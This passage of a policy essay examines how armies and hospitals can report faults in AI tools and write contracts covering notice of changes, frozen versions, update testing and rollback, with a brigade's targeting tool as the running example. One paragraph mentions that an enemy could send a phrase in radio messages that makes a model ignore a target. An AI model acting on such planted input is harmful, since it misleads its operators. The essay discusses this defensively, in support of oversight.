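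An overseer could time the whole process. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article, argues that American procurement pays too much attention to accuracy and reliability and too little to measures such as the average time it takes to change a system in the field. That average would be a good addition if it counted only fixes for dangerous faults.

### What the law makes developers do

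Three sets of civilian rules deal with feedback from users, and they ask very different things of the developer.

| Rules | What users or their employer do | What the developer must do | Does it help the targeting officer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum, December 2025 | Report answers that breach federal principles on truthfulness and neutrality | Provide a way to report them | Perhaps not, since national security systems can be exempt |
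| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Monitor the system, warn the developer of dangers and suspend use | Collect and analyse evidence from use, correct faults or withdraw the system, and report serious incidents | No, if the system is solely for military use |
| US certification rules for health records software | Comment on a piece of decision support | Build in the comment function and let the hospital export the results | No |

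The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued a memorandum on 11 December 2025 to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies that buy language models must get the vendor to provide a feedback mechanism for their staff. A vendor could meet this requirement with an email inbox that it checks once a week. The memorandum is mainly about political bias, though a model that invents a fact might also breach the principle of truthfulness. Trump's order allowed exceptions for national security systems.

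The EU's AI Act requires much more. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices and AI that serves as a safety component in a power grid. A hospital that thinks such a system may endanger people must stop using it and tell the developer and the regulator without undue delay. The developer must collect and analyse evidence of the system's performance for as long as it is in use. If the developer finds that the system breaks the rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system and inform the organisations that use it. It must report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or within ten if somebody has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

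Organisations mostly owe those duties to one another. The control-room engineer who first saw the fault has no right to a personal reply, so her employer would have to promise her one. The Act also excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers hospitals' use of a frontier model that is also sold to armies, but it doesn't cover the brigade's own tool.

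The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as power grids, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a hospital that wants these protections soon would do best to put them in its contract.

Since January 2025, patient-record software in the United States that is federally certified for decision support has had to let clinicians comment on advice based on fixed rules, such as a reminder that two drugs interact. The software must also record which advice appeared, what the clinician did, and when and where. Neither requirement covers predictions from trained models. The comments go to people the hospital chooses, who may not pass them on to the developer. In December 2025 the health department proposed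 cutting back the certification programme, including its requirements for AI decision support. Hospitals should therefore ask for the comment function in their own contracts, and extend it to trained models.

Unlike the brigade's draft agreement, none of these rules entitles an operator to an answer with reasons by a fixed date. The EU's rules come closest to ensuring a repair.

### Why reports don't arrive

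Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle for the targeting officer in reporting a fault. A scout's message may be classified, and so may the fact that the brigade was interested in that truck. Anthropic, for example, couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and a developer in that position learns about a fault only if somebody is allowed to describe it.

The officer could write an unclassified imitation of the message, with invented places and times written in the same format. This takes little effort, but the imitation can leave out the detail that caused the fault. Someone with access to the secret system should run the imitation through the same version and confirm that the same fault occurs. If it doesn't, the developer needs an engineer with a security clearance to look at the original.

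Logs, the records of what users typed and how the model answered, raise a related problem. The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 covers AI services that programmers use to write code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, vendors must guarantee in their contracts that they will not share government data and prompts or train outside models on them. This rule is sensible, because prompts can reveal plans, and a developer's other customers have no right to profit from them. But it also means the developer no longer learns of faults by default. Contracts for the brigade's tool could keep the general ban but let the programme office release selected failures for testing only.

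Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. Without a connection, the device would have to store reports until the unit was back in range, and repairs would have to wait until then too. The brigade should therefore be able to switch off a function or return to an earlier version without contacting anyone.

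Fear of blame also keeps people quiet. An officer who reports that the tool ranked a bus as a troop carrier may have to explain why she approved it. Investigators looking for a culprit can use the same log that programmers use to find the fault. A deploying organisation can reduce the fear by promising not to punish people for honest mistakes they report themselves, as aviation authorities have done for decades, but it can't credibly extend the promise to recklessness or to a possible crime.

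It is hard to estimate how many problems with AI tools go unreported, because developers don't appear to publish how many reports they receive from operators or how often they reply. Hospitals provide a rough comparison. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of the events in which Medicare patients came to harm. At that rate, targeting officers would report seven of every 50 dangerous rankings. Most of the hospital events went unreported because staff didn't think they were the kind of thing to report. This suggests that blame is only part of the problem, and a clear list of examples might help as much as a promise of immunity.

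The developer may then overlook those seven reports. If a company receives a million complaints a month about a popular model and its staff read a random thousand, the chance that they see even one of the brigade's seven is about 0.7 per cent. Counting complaints by topic wouldn't help either, since seven reports about military times would rank far below thousands about essays and recipes. The toolmaker should have a named contact at the developer and a separate queue for uses in which a mistake can kill. It should also combine reports from all its customers before sending them, because a fault that several armies have reproduced is harder to dismiss than one reported by a single officer.

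### What to ask for in the contract

An army can protect itself from bad updates with four contract terms: notice of changes, a frozen version, tests before an update and a right to roll back. All four have drawbacks, and the last three can leave operators on a version with known faults.

Notice of changes is the easiest protection for a supplier to provide. The Starshield satellite network in Ukraine shows what can happen without it. In 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, someone slowed the network until interceptor drones that relied on it could no longer keep up with Russian drones and missiles. People have blamed both the American administration and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the network. The military analyst Michael Kofman believed that Germany and Poland were paying for the Ukrainian subscriptions. In such an arrangement, a supplier could warn the paying customer without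 the warning reaching the drone crews, so the contract should name the units that must receive notice.

Two weeks' notice might be enough for a change to an AI system's display, and 60 days for a new model. The notice should list what the new version does differently, including any new refusals. An urgent security repair can't wait that long, so the developer should be free to install it first and explain it the same day.

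A frozen version stays the same until the customer agrees to change it. Some developers already let companies choose a dated version of a model, but they eventually retire it because keeping old models running takes up expensive computers. An army that holds its own copy is in a stronger position if it also has the legal right to keep using it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the September instruction requires contracts to secure enough intellectual property and data rights for the Pentagon to operate, maintain and modify its software over the long term. A frontier developer may refuse to let a customer modify its model, so the army should at least ask for the right to keep running a version for a fixed period after the developer retires it.

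A tool can become less effective even if its model is frozen, because the drone feed, the map, the way scouts write and the enemy's behaviour can all change. Lord and Patt give the example of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell whose software could not adapt. Its efficiency in Ukraine fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks as Russian forces adjusted their electronic warfare. Similarly, a targeting model that learned to recognise last spring's camouflage could become much less accurate when the enemy changes its camouflage.

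The brigade uses tests of an update to decide whether to leave the frozen version. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* representative cases, the brigade can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. (With an error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.) If the model reads 200 scout messages without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a deadly misreading happens less than once in 1,000 messages, the brigade would need about 3,000 messages in a row without one.

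Working out the right answers for 3,000 messages at a minute each takes 50 hours, slightly more than the 48 hours that the brigade's 12 users give in a two-week cycle. They can reuse most of the messages for the next update if the developer hasn't trained on them. They should still add new ones every time, because a test made only of old messages can miss faults that have appeared since.

The right to roll back protects the brigade from faults that the tests miss. It is of little use if a programmer has to find an old backup during an attack, so the toolmaker has to keep the old version installed and make sure it can open files that the new one has saved. The contract should let the brigade commander order a rollback without the developer's consent, and should require occasional practice rollbacks.

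The drawback is that known faults stay in use. The risk depends largely on whether an enemy can trigger the fault. If the old version sometimes confuses two types of lorry, officers who know about it can double-check. But if a certain phrase in a radio message makes the old version ignore a target, an enemy who knows this could send the phrase every day, and warning officers wouldn't be enough. A contract could let the brigade keep a version with a fault that an enemy can't trigger for 90 days, renewable if the users agree. If an enemy can exploit the fault, the brigade should have to update, filter the input or turn off the function within days.

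Supporting old versions also costs the developer money. If ten brigades run five versions between them, the developer has to make and test each fix five times. An army could limit itself to two supported versions and let one brigade take each update a few weeks before the rest. That brigade bears more of the risk, so it should have an engineer on hand, and the brigades should take turns going first.

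Parts of the tool can be updated on different schedules too. Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, recommend that the Pentagon run separate cycles of development and use for different missions, so that the slowest doesn't delay the others. In the brigade, the map could be updated every two weeks, the ranking rules every month and the frontier model twice a year, while security fixes could be released whenever they are ready.

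A frozen version and a rollback are useless if the service disappears, as it did for users of Claude Fable 5. An army that runs its own copy has some protection, but it may still have to stop using a model that turns out to be dangerous. The targeting officers should therefore practise working without the tool in an exercise every few months. Those who joined after it arrived may never have ranked a list of targets by hand.
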